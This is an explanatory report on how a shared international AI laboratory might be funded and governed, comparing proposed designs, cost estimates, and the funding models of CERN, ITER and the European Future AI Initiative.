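# Funders and investors in a shared international AI laboratory

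## What a shared AI laboratory would do and what it would cost

A shared AI laboratory is a research organisation that several countries set up, fund and oversee together, with or without companies and foundations as partners. Academics, think tanks and some politicians have proposed one, but they disagree about what it should do, who should belong to it and whether it should sell anything. No such laboratory currently operates at the scale of the leading AI companies. The closest existing example, the European Future AI Initiative, is a regional project of seven countries.

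One motive for sharing a laboratory is cost. The most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, are trained on many thousands of specialised processors. These processors, and the hours of their use, are called compute. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5, and conclude that a mid-sized economy has little hope of building a frontier model alone.

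The other motive is safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse rather than more capable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) classes this research as a public good that may be underfunded by default, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the International Center for Future Generations, cites a RAND analysis which found that the leading companies invest far more in capability than in safety.

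### Why CERN is the usual comparison

Most of the proposals borrow the name of CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle-physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border. European countries founded it in 1954 with help from UNESCO. Its prime aim, according to Schukraft's *CERN, a working example of global scientific collaboration*, was to pool European resources for basic research beyond the means of individual countries. When Schukraft wrote, CERN was still building its largest accelerator and had 20 member states and a yearly budget of about 1 billion Swiss francs.

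*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to one advocate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, has since promised to propose a European AI research council modelled on CERN. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, points out that CERN's members worked at a scale none of them could have reached alone, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the same reasoning to processors. A large compute cluster, like a particle accelerator, is expensive and specialised, and it can be shared.

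The comparison with CERN is weaker on funding. Particle physics yields findings that hardly anybody can sell, and no company runs a rival accelerator, whereas a frontier model is a product with paying customers and military uses. CERN is therefore a good precedent for sharing costs among governments but a poor one for dealing with investors. The politics also differ. CERN's founders were mostly Western Europeans who shared a discipline, as CERN Courier's *New CERNs for a fractured world* recalls, whereas similar new bodies will have to span many more countries and cope with possible capture by multinational companies. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that political agreement creates the conditions for joint technical work, rather than the other way round, so governments should first build an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

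The name "CERN for AI" also covers very different things. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American institute RAND, sorts overlapping and competing descriptions of what such a laboratory would do into five concepts. It proposes judging each concept as one might judge a business, using Porter's five forces, a tool that weighs rivals, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers. This is sensible, because who will pay for a laboratory depends largely on whether it has rivals and customers. Three designs are enough for a discussion of funding.

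### Three designs

The narrowest design, which Ho and colleagues call the AI Safety Project, would do only safety research. It would own substantial compute, employ engineers, and recruit leading experts to work together on how to build and release advanced AI so that it is reliable and harder to misuse. Its scale would be modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, though its founders need not all be governments. Ho and colleagues expect countries and companies already worried about the risks to start it, and broader membership to follow, so that its results are taken seriously around the world. Safety findings would be public. To encourage membership, members could jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or receive cheap licences to them.

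Its weak point is access, because safety researchers need to study advanced models and in this design the models belong to companies. A visiting researcher might copy a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves), clone it from its answers, or learn enough to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues think that restricting membership and carefully separating information could contain this risk. They add that some work needs less access. Researchers can develop tests of dangerous abilities through an ordinary paid connection to a model, and those who study a model's inner workings need weights, but perhaps not those of the newest model. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the risky systems, though joint appointments might ease this problem.

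A company that lets a safety laboratory study its frontier model is contributing in kind rather than in cash, and this access may be worth more to the laboratory than any grant. If the companies refuse access, the laboratory must train large models of its own, and it is then no longer the cheap design.

A second design is a shared computing cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a CERN for AI that, in its simplest form, would provide computing resources to any large AI research project. A variant would reserve them for public goods such as medical research or clean energy. Because the members decide who gets time on the cluster but the users decide what to do with it, this laboratory helps safety only as far as its allocation rules do. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues combine the shared cluster with a research programme in *CERN for AI*, a proposal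 from the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank. Their laboratory would back between three and ten lines of work on trustworthy AI that companies neglect, and could still train large models like the commercial ones. They note that, because the laboratory would own its machines, the members could recover most of what they spent on infrastructure by renting the clusters to companies and universities if the research failed.

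In the most ambitious design, the laboratory would build frontier models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the purest version, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the economically valuable work that people do.) Member states would outlaw every other training run above a fixed amount of computation. The paper suggests 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the 10^25 that Juijn and colleagues give for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Cloud providers would enforce the limit, backed by controls on the trade in AI chips. Inside the consortium, scientists would start with systems no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, extend them slowly if that worked, and stop if it did not.

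Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether states would ever agree to such a ban, but they acknowledge other difficulties. Safer designs may perform worse, which they call a safety tax. Compute may become a poor measure of ability as algorithms improve, in which case the limit would have to fall over time. A single secret facility might also do safety research more slowly than many competing groups would. They promise the benefits to all member states equally, which matters because a lawful monopoly on advanced AI could be extremely profitable for anyone with a claim on its income.

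Other proposals for a frontier laboratory include no worldwide ban, or only a partial one. Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with real AI capacity other than the United States and China, to catch up with the leaders. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, would merge the existing frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would have a coalition of democracies contract the work out to existing companies. Ho and colleagues propose a more modest Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that might develop advanced AI, or only buy access to it, for societies that the market serves badly.

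Designs for a shared laboratory differ widely. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, presents a joint laboratory as an alternative to a national "AGI Manhattan Project". The paper draws precedents for the laboratory's rules from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the deadliest viruses. Much of the paper covers how to keep sensitive research from leaking and how to plan for a global security threat that advanced AI might create. CERN, by contrast, is known for open science. A laboratory modelled on a virus facility would spend heavily on security and could not freely sell or publish its findings, so it would have less to offer a backer who hopes for income.

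### Funders, investors, profits and votes

The backers of such a laboratory are either funders, who give money or resources and expect no financial return, or investors, who expect their money back with a profit. A government that asks for no dividend may still want the building in its own country, contracts for its own industry or early use of the models, and these demands can affect research as much as a shareholder's can.

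Profit and control are also separate rights, though an ordinary company share gives its holder both a part of the profit and a vote. The founders of a laboratory can separate them by issuing non-voting shares, which give profit without a vote, or by giving member states seats on a governing council, which carry a vote but no profit. Forethought proposes that companies be allowed to buy shares but that only countries vote. A foundation that makes a grant often has neither right, and influences the laboratory through the conditions it attaches and its freedom not to renew. We therefore learn little from hearing that a laboratory has "private money" in it unless we also know which of these rights the money bought.

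### What the proposals would cost

Cost estimates range from millions to a trillion, mostly because they cover different things. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) has the lowest estimate. It proposes an institute of scholars to develop concepts for governing AI, with no shared infrastructure. *Harnessing AI* provides the estimate for the Global Public Benefit AI Lab, a public-private frontier laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues project what the leading developers will spend, which a newcomer would have to match.

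| Source | Date | What the money pays for | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Policy Institute | March 2026 | About 14 resident scholars, no large compute | About $12 million a year |
| *Harnessing AI* | 2024 | Global Public Benefit AI Lab and its supply chain | At least $15 billion to start |
| Juijn and colleagues | 2024, for 2025–2028 | European laboratory with 200,000 Nvidia superchips and 3,000 staff | €30–35 billion over three years |
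| Abecassis and colleagues | November 2025 | The world's leading compute cluster | $3 billion in 2025, $20.6 billion in 2028 |
| Abecassis and colleagues | November 2025 | The world's most expensive single training run | $0.5 billion in 2025, $6.6 billion in 2028 |
| Forethought | January 2026 | The largest single training run | $1 trillion by the end of the decade |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The projected price of the leading training run grows about 2.4-fold a year between 2025 and 2028. At that pace, it would reach roughly $37 billion in 2030, about a twenty-seventh of MacAskill's $1 trillion, and would not reach his figure until about 2034. MacAskill also appeals to the trend in compute, but he describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. His figure is best treated as an upper bound on what a shared laboratory might cost. He also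 doubts that governments could easily put that much into one project.

For comparison, Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that as of their first-quarter results, those four companies alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent in a year. At that rate they would spend $15 billion in about eight days, the whole three-year budget of Juijn and colleagues in under three weeks, and a trillion dollars in more than sixteen months.

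The comparison overstates the gap somewhat. Much of what the companies build serves their customers, and a shared laboratory need not serve the public on that scale. Abecassis and colleagues explain that the cost of running a model rises with the number of its users, while the cost of training it does not. They also note that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Even so, the figure from Juijn and colleagues now looks like the minimum needed to compete, at best. They estimated what a laboratory would need to be competitive by 2026 from information available in 2024, when Microsoft's capital spending was $19 billion a quarter.

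### A rough yearly budget for two laboratories

Juijn and colleagues state their unit prices, so one can estimate the cost of a smaller laboratory from them. A GB200 superchip (an Nvidia unit that holds two AI chips) costs €65,000, and network equipment adds 43 per cent. Buildings, cooling and power equipment cost €14 million per megawatt, and 200,000 superchips draw 470 megawatts. They assume that electricity costs €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, that the machines are busy 80 per cent of the time, and that cooling and other overheads add a quarter to power use. The average employee costs €500,000 a year. Their published breakdown lists electricity at €1.5 billion over three years, while these assumptions give about €0.9 billion. However, it also rounds the network cost down by nearly as much as that difference, so the total of €31.5 billion still holds when recalculated.

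The breakdown has no line for security, although its authors call for several levels of it. To cover it, the budgets below add 10 per cent of all other costs. That rate is a guess. It is the same for both laboratories because a safety laboratory that borrows a frontier model has to guard it about as well as the owner would.

The frontier laboratory in the table has the 200,000 superchips and 3,000 staff of the original proposal. The safety laboratory has an assumed 10,000 superchips and 500 staff. Juijn and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the equivalent of 2,000 to 5,000 chips of this generation, so the safety laboratory could train experimental models of GPT-4's class and examine larger models on loan, but it could not produce a frontier model of 2026. Both budgets spread the purchase of equipment and buildings evenly over three years. The frontier laboratory's operating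 budget follows the original proposal. The safety laboratory gets €50 million for operations, more than its share by number of chips, because a treaty body is expensive to govern even when it is small.

| € million a year | Safety research only | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and network | 310 | 6,200 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 110 | 2,190 |
| Electricity | 14 | 290 |
| Staff | 250 | 1,500 |
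| Operations and governance | 50 | 330 |
| Security (10 per cent of the above) | 73 | 1,050 |
| Total | about 810 | about 11,560 |

A safety laboratory would cost about €0.8 billion a year and a frontier laboratory about €11.6 billion, roughly fourteen times as much. Both estimates are reliable to only about one significant figure. The safety laboratory's cost depends heavily on how much compute safety research needs, because every additional 10,000 superchips would add about €0.48 billion a year, including security.

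The cost also depends on pay. Staff pay makes up almost a third of the safety budget and about an eighth of the frontier budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that covers most US government workers, and senior researchers five times that cap or more. Companies can also offer shares, which a laboratory without investors cannot. If the laboratories had to double average pay, the safety budget would rise by a third and the frontier budget by a seventh.

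Yearly averages hide how much of the money is needed near the start. The safety laboratory would have to spend about €1.3 billion on equipment and buildings before producing anything, and the frontier laboratory about €25 billion. Renting would spread the cost, but Juijn and colleagues warn that renting from foreign cloud providers brings dependence and security risks.

The second affects only the frontier laboratory, and it is much worse. Abecassis and colleagues project that the price of the leading cluster will grow about 1.9-fold a year, which would make it nearly seven times as high after three years. If a frontier laboratory replaced its machines after three years and wanted to hold its place, its combined yearly bill for chips, network and buildings would rise from €8.4 billion to around €58 billion. A safety laboratory's costs would not have to rise in this way, or would at least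 rise more slowly, provided that companies kept lending it their newer models.

### Which money could carry which laboratory

Governments could easily afford the safety laboratory. It would cost about as much as CERN did in Schukraft's day, not adjusted for inflation, and twenty member states would each pay an average of €40 million a year. Foundations could fund part of it. Humanity AI, a coalition that includes the Ford and MacArthur foundations, has pledged $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). The MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* reports that Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and foundations, started with $400 million and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Both have purposes other than safety research,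 so their money is not freely available, but they show that donors can raise sums of about the right size. Companies would contribute mainly in kind, through access to models and computing time. Investors would have little reason to invest, since the laboratory would give away its main product.

A laboratory that only shares compute can raise extra money by charging some of its users. Members can also pay their dues in machine hours. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that EU commitments alone to public computing infrastructure exceed €20 billion, including five planned "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each.

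Philanthropy alone could not fund a frontier laboratory. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, told Fast Company that the foundation's entire $9 billion in assets would not come close to what technology companies and their investors are spending. On the budgets above, that endowment would run the safety laboratory for about a decade and the frontier laboratory for less than a year. A large bloc of governments could pay for the frontier laboratory's first three years; Juijn and colleagues compare the sum to the EU's existing programme for the chip industry, and they would accept private co-funding after strict screening. The second generation of machines would strain public budgets and make private investment hard to avoid, whether investors buy shares or lend against future income, as in the plan for the Global Public Benefit AI Lab. An Institute for Law & AI commentary on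 a joint American and Chinese laboratory suggests that frontier development may eventually need investors the size of states in any case.

The alternative to spending ever larger sums is to remove the need to keep pace with rivals. Frontier budgets grow mostly because rivals buy bigger clusters every year. A ban like the one MAGIC proposes would leave the consortium with no lawful rivals, so it could keep its machines for as long as its researchers found them useful. Governments that wanted a frontier laboratory without investors would have a financial reason to seek such a ban, in addition to the safety reasons in the MAGIC proposal.

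## Contributions from governments and industry without a financial return

Governments that fund a laboratory without investors must agree on how much each will contribute, in what form, and who will decide how to spend the money. CERN and ITER took nearly opposite approaches. CERN collects cash from its members and buys what it needs, while ITER's members supply most of the machine as finished parts made by their own industries.

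### CERN: cash on a scale

CERN's convention, signed in 1953, ties each country's payment to its national income. The council, on which every member state sits, averages each member's net national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. A country with a tenth of the members' combined income pays a tenth of the budget, although the council may cap any country's share. The director-general proposes a budget within a rolling five-year plan, the council votes on it, and the members pay in Swiss francs. In 2025 CERN had 25 members, which together paid about 1.2 billion francs a year. Germany pays the most, about a fifth, and several small countries pay well under 1 per cent.

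Each member has one vote on the council, however much it contributes. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs a two-thirds majority. A country with large arrears can lose its vote.

To see why the higher threshold matters, suppose the seven countries behind the European Future AI Initiative used CERN's contribution scale to split the cost of a safety laboratory with a budget of €810 million a year. The table uses rounded 2024 GDP figures in place of national income.

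| Country | Share of the bill | Payment, € million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 37% | 300 |
| France | 25% | 200 |
| Italy | 19% | 150 |
| Netherlands | 9% | 75 |
| Poland | 7% | 60 |
| Finland | 2% | 20 |
| Luxembourg | 1% | 6 |

Germany would pay about fifty times as much as Luxembourg, but each would have one vote. Under a simple majority, the four smallest payers, which cover a fifth of the bill, could outvote the three that cover the rest. A two-thirds rule requires five votes out of seven, so Germany, France and Italy could block a budget but could not pass one alone. Large countries have accepted such terms at CERN for seventy years, perhaps because particle physics does not threaten their other interests. They might not accept them for a laboratory whose product matters to their armies and industries.

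Cash gives the management control over what it buys and in which order. It also makes the total cost visible, because one organisation pays nearly all the bills for the accelerator. But the laboratory's income hardly changes when its costs do. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and in 2001 the management found that it would cost several hundred million francs more than planned. The members did not raise their payments to match, so CERN cut other research, borrowed, and moved the start from 2005 to 2007. The first beams circulated in September 2008.

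CERN therefore handled the overrun mainly by delaying the machine, but it did finish it. The United States, where Congress funds such projects year by year, cancelled its own larger accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. A safety laboratory could tolerate a delay like CERN's, but a frontier laboratory would struggle to, because its rivals would have replaced their machines in the meantime.

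### ITER: parts in place of cash

ITER has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU, as host, covers about 45 per cent of the construction cost, and each of the others covers about 9 per cent. Members make roughly nine tenths of these contributions in kind.

The negotiators divided the machine into packages and gave each a fixed value in a special unit of account. Each member took on packages up to the value of its share. An agency in each member's territory places the contracts, usually with local firms, and sends the finished parts to Cadarache in southern France, where a central organisation assembles them. A member receives the agreed credit for a part, whatever it costs to make. The members also contribute a smaller amount of cash towards the central staff and assembly.

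This protects each member from the others' overruns. If a Japanese magnet costs twice its agreed value, Japan pays the difference. The drawback is that nobody can reliably add up the cost of the whole machine, because the members keep their own accounts, pay different wages and need not publish what they spent. When they signed the agreement in 2006, the usual estimate for construction was about €5 billion. Later estimates passed €20 billion, and in 2024 the management proposed a new schedule that would add another €5 billion.

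In-kind contributions also slowed the work. The central organisation had to fit together parts from suppliers it did not employ and could not dismiss. Six of the members made superconducting cable for a single set of magnets, largely because each wanted its own industry to learn how to make it. Segments of the vacuum vessel arrived with edges that did not match well enough to weld, and cooling pipes on the heat shields cracked. An outside review in 2013 criticised a structure in which the central managers were responsible for the schedule but had little authority over the national agencies.

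The members first hoped to switch the machine on in 2016. Under the 2024 schedule, research will start in 2034, with a more complete machine than the one planned for 2016, and operation with full fusion fuel will start in 2039. Some of this delay would have happened however the members paid, since nobody had built such a machine before, but a laboratory funded in cash would have had little reason to buy the same cable from six places.

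A member that supplies an irreplaceable part is also hard to exclude. CERN's council ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 over the war in Ukraine, but Russia remains a full member of ITER. It shipped one of the machine's large ring magnets months after the invasion.

Contributions of compute would avoid some of these difficulties, because hours on the same type of processor are much more alike than magnets are. However, a large training run needs thousands of processors close together on a fast network, so the same number of hours spread across seven countries would not be a substitute. Hours also lose value as chips improve, so a member could meet a five-year promise with outdated machines. One remedy, suggested by ITER's fixed credits, is to count contributions in standard hours adjusted for chip speed. This would not solve the security problem, because a country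 that houses the processors has physical access to any model trained on them.

### Contracts that follow the money

Governments that contribute without seeking a profit often ask for contracts for their own firms. The European Space Agency makes this a formal rule, known as geographical return or *juste retour*, under which a country's firms should receive a share of contracts that roughly matches the country's share of the budget. ITER applies the same idea through its contributions in kind. CERN applies a weaker form. It normally buys from the lowest bidder that meets the specification, but firms from a country that has won few contracts may match the lowest price if their own bid was within 20 per cent of it.

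Such rules win political support because ministers can point to jobs at home. They also raise costs, because the agency cannot always choose the best supplier and has to split work that one firm could do. The 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended phasing out geographical return in the space sector for similar reasons.

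The rule also affects which research gets done. Members of the space agency choose how much to contribute to many of its programmes, and they tend to favour those that suit their industries. Italy, for example, paid the largest share of the cost of Vega, a small rocket whose main contractor is Italian. Programmes that suit an existing industry find sponsors more easily than those that only produce knowledge.

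In an AI laboratory the distortion could be worse. Chips and network equipment make up more than half of the frontier budget estimated earlier and more than a third of the safety budget, and few countries could supply them. The other members could recover their contributions only through spending on buildings, electricity, staff and research, so they would compete to host the data centre and press for research that helps their own manufacturers. A country with a car industry, for example, has an obvious use for models that predict how objects move. No comparable industry would press for research into a model's inner workings, and much of that research benefits everyone equally. A strict rule on returns would therefore tend to make safety research a lower priority. Members could soften the rule by counting places for their researchers and access to published results as part of their return.

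### The European Future AI Initiative

The first attempt to combine several of these methods for AI dates from 2 December 2026. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission to pool public computing capacity and private investment, according to the French presidency's launch statement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). President Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired the summit in Paris where they announced it.

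The Élysée puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews. Private partners have pledged €800 million of support over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. Libnanews notes that the Élysée's statement does not break this sum down by company or specify how much of it the laboratory will receive in cash. The founding partners include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a report in the Polish newspaper Super Express, attributes more than €800 million to these two companies alone.

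The private pledge averages €160 million a year, about a fifth of the cost of the safety laboratory in the earlier budget and little more than 1 per cent of the cost of the frontier laboratory. If most of it arrives as computing time on the partners' terms, the laboratory's directors will have much less freedom than that average suggests, partly because they cannot use computing time to pay researchers.

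The seven governments are studying whether to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years. This equals about 11,400 processors running nonstop, or about 14,300 if they were busy 80 per cent of the time, as Juijn and colleagues assume for their laboratory. The safety laboratory in the earlier budget would get about 140 million hours a year from its 20,000 chips, and the frontier laboratory would get about 2.8 billion. EFAI would have about 70 per cent of the safety laboratory's computing and under 4 per cent of the frontier laboratory's, if its processors were as good. The governments have not announced the sites or each country's share, and Libnanews points out that the value of the hours will depend on the machines and on whether enough of them can work together.

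The processor hours do not fit easily into the announced total. At Juijn and colleagues' unit prices, an hour costs about €3.10 if the equipment lasts three years, or €1.90 if it lasts five. Five years of EFAI's hours would cost between €0.95 billion and €1.55 billion, but subtracting the private pledge from €1 billion leaves only €200 million. Unless the real total is far above €1 billion, the governments either left the hours out or valued them well below the cost of new machines. Time on existing computers may seem almost free to a finance ministry, but giving it to EFAI takes it from universities and start-ups that would otherwise use it.

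EFAI will consist of a consortium and a laboratory. The states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, an EU legal form for projects shared by several countries. It will hold the pooled computing capacity, remain open to other states and own the laboratory. The laboratory will be a non-profit European company that hires the researchers, chooses the projects and divides the compute among them. If this arrangement holds, a chip supplier could pay for much of the laboratory without owning a share of it.

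An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first lines of research and the rules for allocating public resources. It includes Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network and Piotr Sankowski, who directs the Polish research institute IDEAS. Its researchers and entrepreneurs serve in a personal capacity. The organisers plan to name more contributors when operations begin in the second quarter of 2027.

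The planned research covers models that predict how a physical scene will change after an action, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science. Neither Libnanews nor Super Express lists safety research among the aims, and neither reports a reserved budget for it or a rule on when to stop a dangerous project. The laboratory's leaders will set the first programmes, so they could still add safety work. As launched, though, EFAI provides evidence about how to pay for shared AI research in general, but little about how to protect safety research within it.

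The founders want both open science and new companies that exploit the results, but Libnanews notes that the statement sets no licences for findings, models or their weights. Those licences will determine whether a partner's €100 million is closer to a gift or to an early purchase. The reported terms also do not settle whether the companies will get seats, early access to results or a say in the choice of projects.

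The legal form does not rule out such rights. The European Commission explains that a consortium of this type may bring in private entities and industry where the founding states think it appropriate. NGI Commons' *DC* describes an existing consortium for open digital infrastructure, which has an assembly of members that sets the strategy, a director who runs daily business and an advisory board. If EFAI copies this structure, the partners' influence will depend on whether companies may join the assembly and whether they may vote there.

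EFAI closely resembles an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission, the European Frontier AI Initiative. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that this plan also included a non-profit laboratory, new companies based on its results and work on models of the physical world. The plan's funding, location and leadership were then undecided. Its launch was due in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. The announced goals included models that were "more reliable" and "more aligned with our values". If EFAI is the same project under a new name, it started three quarters late, and reliability has become less prominent.

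### Rules for a larger European laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published the proposal by Juijn and colleagues, has also set out who should fund and control a much larger laboratory. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose that the core funding come from the EU, the member countries and selected private partners. Companies could also pay for particular programmes, and the laboratory would earn further income by licensing its technology and renting out spare compute.

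The founding members would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners in the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at different levels, so a country might take part in some of the work without seeing the most sensitive technology. ITER would be a poor model because it shares its know-how with every member.

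The member countries would keep control through a board of their representatives. Two boards of independent experts would advise this board, one on whether the research still served the laboratory's mission and the other on when to scale up or release a system. Much of the research would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme directors choose projects and fund outside teams with little interference. In-house teams would handle work that needs secrecy or close collaboration.

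A private partner could thus contribute to the core budget without gaining ultimate control. The strict screening that Juijn and colleagues require can keep out an unsuitable company before it pays, but it cannot prevent the laboratory from becoming dependent on a suitable one. A company that funds a whole programme can force its closure by leaving, even without a vote on the board. The effect would be greatest in programmes that earn no licence fees. Core funding from members is therefore a safer source of money for safety research than fees tied to a programme.

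Abecassis and colleagues would rely more on pooling what countries already have. Their partnership of AI bridge powers would combine its members' compute, but even if members pooled all of it, the partnership would remain well behind the Americans. The planned European gigafactories would help, since together they would have over forty times as many processors as EFAI's hours represent.

Access to the gigafactories would not be free, however. The German broadcaster DW reports that the EU and its member states will put up €10 billion for them and private investors €20 billion. Those investors will want paying customers. Governments could give a shared laboratory the use of the third they paid for, but they would have to buy the rest at a commercial price. A laboratory with no investors of its own would then still send much of its budget to the gigafactories' investors.

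### Does the laboratory need a treaty?

One objection to calling any of these plans a CERN for AI is that they lack a treaty like CERN's. CERN's members owe their dues under an international agreement that their parliaments ratified, and countries outside the EU belong on equal terms. The EU's projects depend on EU law, on budgets that governments renegotiate every seven years, and often on voluntary offers. ITPro's *Will the future of AI be made in Europe?* explains that RAISE, the EU's resource for AI in science, is a virtual institute that coordinates research. In EFAI, each country still has to join the consortium through its own national procedure, and the processor hours are under study rather than obligatory.

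Petropoulos and colleagues reply that existing EU law is good enough. They recommend a Joint Undertaking, which the EU can create under Article 187 of its own treaty to run a research programme with partners. They base this on a legal comparison they commissioned from The Good Lobby, a Brussels organisation, and argue that a Joint Undertaking would combine public accountability with the freedom to act quickly. EuroHPC, which collects and distributes the gigafactory money, is a Joint Undertaking. Some Joint Undertakings give industry seats and votes on their governing boards, so the founders would have to write the members' control into the regulation.

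A treaty also binds its members less than the objection implies. Spain left CERN in 1969 and returned only in 1983. ITER's agreement is stricter. A member could not withdraw during the first ten years, and one that leaves later still owes its full share of the construction cost. The protection comes from such terms, which governments could put into a contract under EU law as well as into a treaty. A treaty's real advantage is that it could attract members from outside the EU, which a laboratory needs if it is meant to spread safety research beyond Europe. Britain, Canada or Japan would have little reason to pay a full share into a body whose rules the EU could change without them.

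### What governments want in return

Funding without a financial return can reduce conflicts of interest. A laboratory whose backers expect no dividend need not release a model to meet a sales target. The Centre for Future Generations argues that a public-private non-profit would escape much of the commercial pressure to "release or perish", and could try research that companies avoid.

Governments have other reasons to act quickly. At the summit that launched EFAI, Macron said of Europe's competition with the United States and China that "we want to win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen wanted investment to go where dependence on others is most dangerous. The Polish deputy minister Dariusz Standerski told Super Express that the next breakthroughs in AI must be made in Europe as well as used there. Telecompaper's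 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the laboratory as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

These aims are reasonable, and dependence on foreign suppliers is a real risk, but they give governments a reason to want speed, much as shareholders would. A government that funds a laboratory to catch up with America will not welcome a six-month pause for safety tests, particularly before an election. EFAI's own funding does not fit these aims perfectly, since one of its main partners is AMD, an American chipmaker. According to *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* (Lilly, 2026), AMD also supplies the processors for the EU's next flagship supercomputer, so it has a commercial interest in European researchers knowing its products.

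Competition for prestige can delay a shared project by years. In the early 2000s ITER's members agreed on most of the design, but they did not settle until 2005 whether to build it in France or Japan. Japan accepted the French site in return for a fifth of the research posts, a share of Europe's contracts and the right to nominate the first director-general. None of these concessions improved the machine, and the last let politics influence the choice of its manager.

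Military use is the hardest case. CERN's convention forbids work for military requirements and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. These rules support each other, because a government gains little military advantage from research that its rivals can read. An AI laboratory could likewise publish most of its safety findings, but not the weights of a dangerous model. The Centre for Future Generations wants its European laboratory to take on security-sensitive and dual-use (civilian and military) work, and lists reliable defence systems among the benefits. The reported terms of EFAI include no ban on military research. A defence ministry that pays for such work may value reliability highly, and in that respect could be a good funder of safety research. But it would also have strong reasons to keep the results secret, including those that would help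 other countries make their systems safe.

CERN gives each member country one vote, which offers some protection when members want different things. If France wanted a programme for its own industry, the other members could refuse to pay for it. But the rule does not protect against an aim that all the members share, and the seven countries behind EFAI agree that Europe must catch up.

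## Grants for safety research

A government that wants to catch up in AI can justify paying for capable models because its ministries and industries will use them. Safety research is harder to justify in a national budget. If a laboratory in Montreal found a reliable way to tell when a model was deceiving its users, companies in California and Shenzhen could use the method for free.

### Why markets pay for too little safety research

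As Ho and colleagues observed, safety research is a public good because nobody has to pay to benefit from it, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the rest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of disease as other examples. They argue that markets may provide too little AI safety because a company that takes a safety measure bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit. Each company or country can then free ride, spending little and hoping to gain from what the others spend.

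The safety laboratory budgeted earlier would cost about €810 million a year. Suppose that six countries would each gain €200 million a year from its work. Their combined benefit would be €1.2 billion a year, so the laboratory is worth having. But no country would build it alone, because that country would pay €810 million for a benefit of €200 million. The table shows the result when different numbers of countries split the cost equally.

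| Countries that pay | Cost to each payer, € million | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 135 | 65 | – |
| 5 | 162 | 38 | 200 |
| 4 | 202.5 | −2.5 | 200 |
| 1 | 810 | −610 | 200 |

The laboratory can continue if one of the six countries does not pay. If two do not pay, the remaining four would lose slightly by continuing, so the laboratory closes. Every government would like to be the one that does not pay, so each has a reason to wait and see what the others do. An agreement that takes effect only when all six have signed removes this reason, because a country that stays out then gets nothing.

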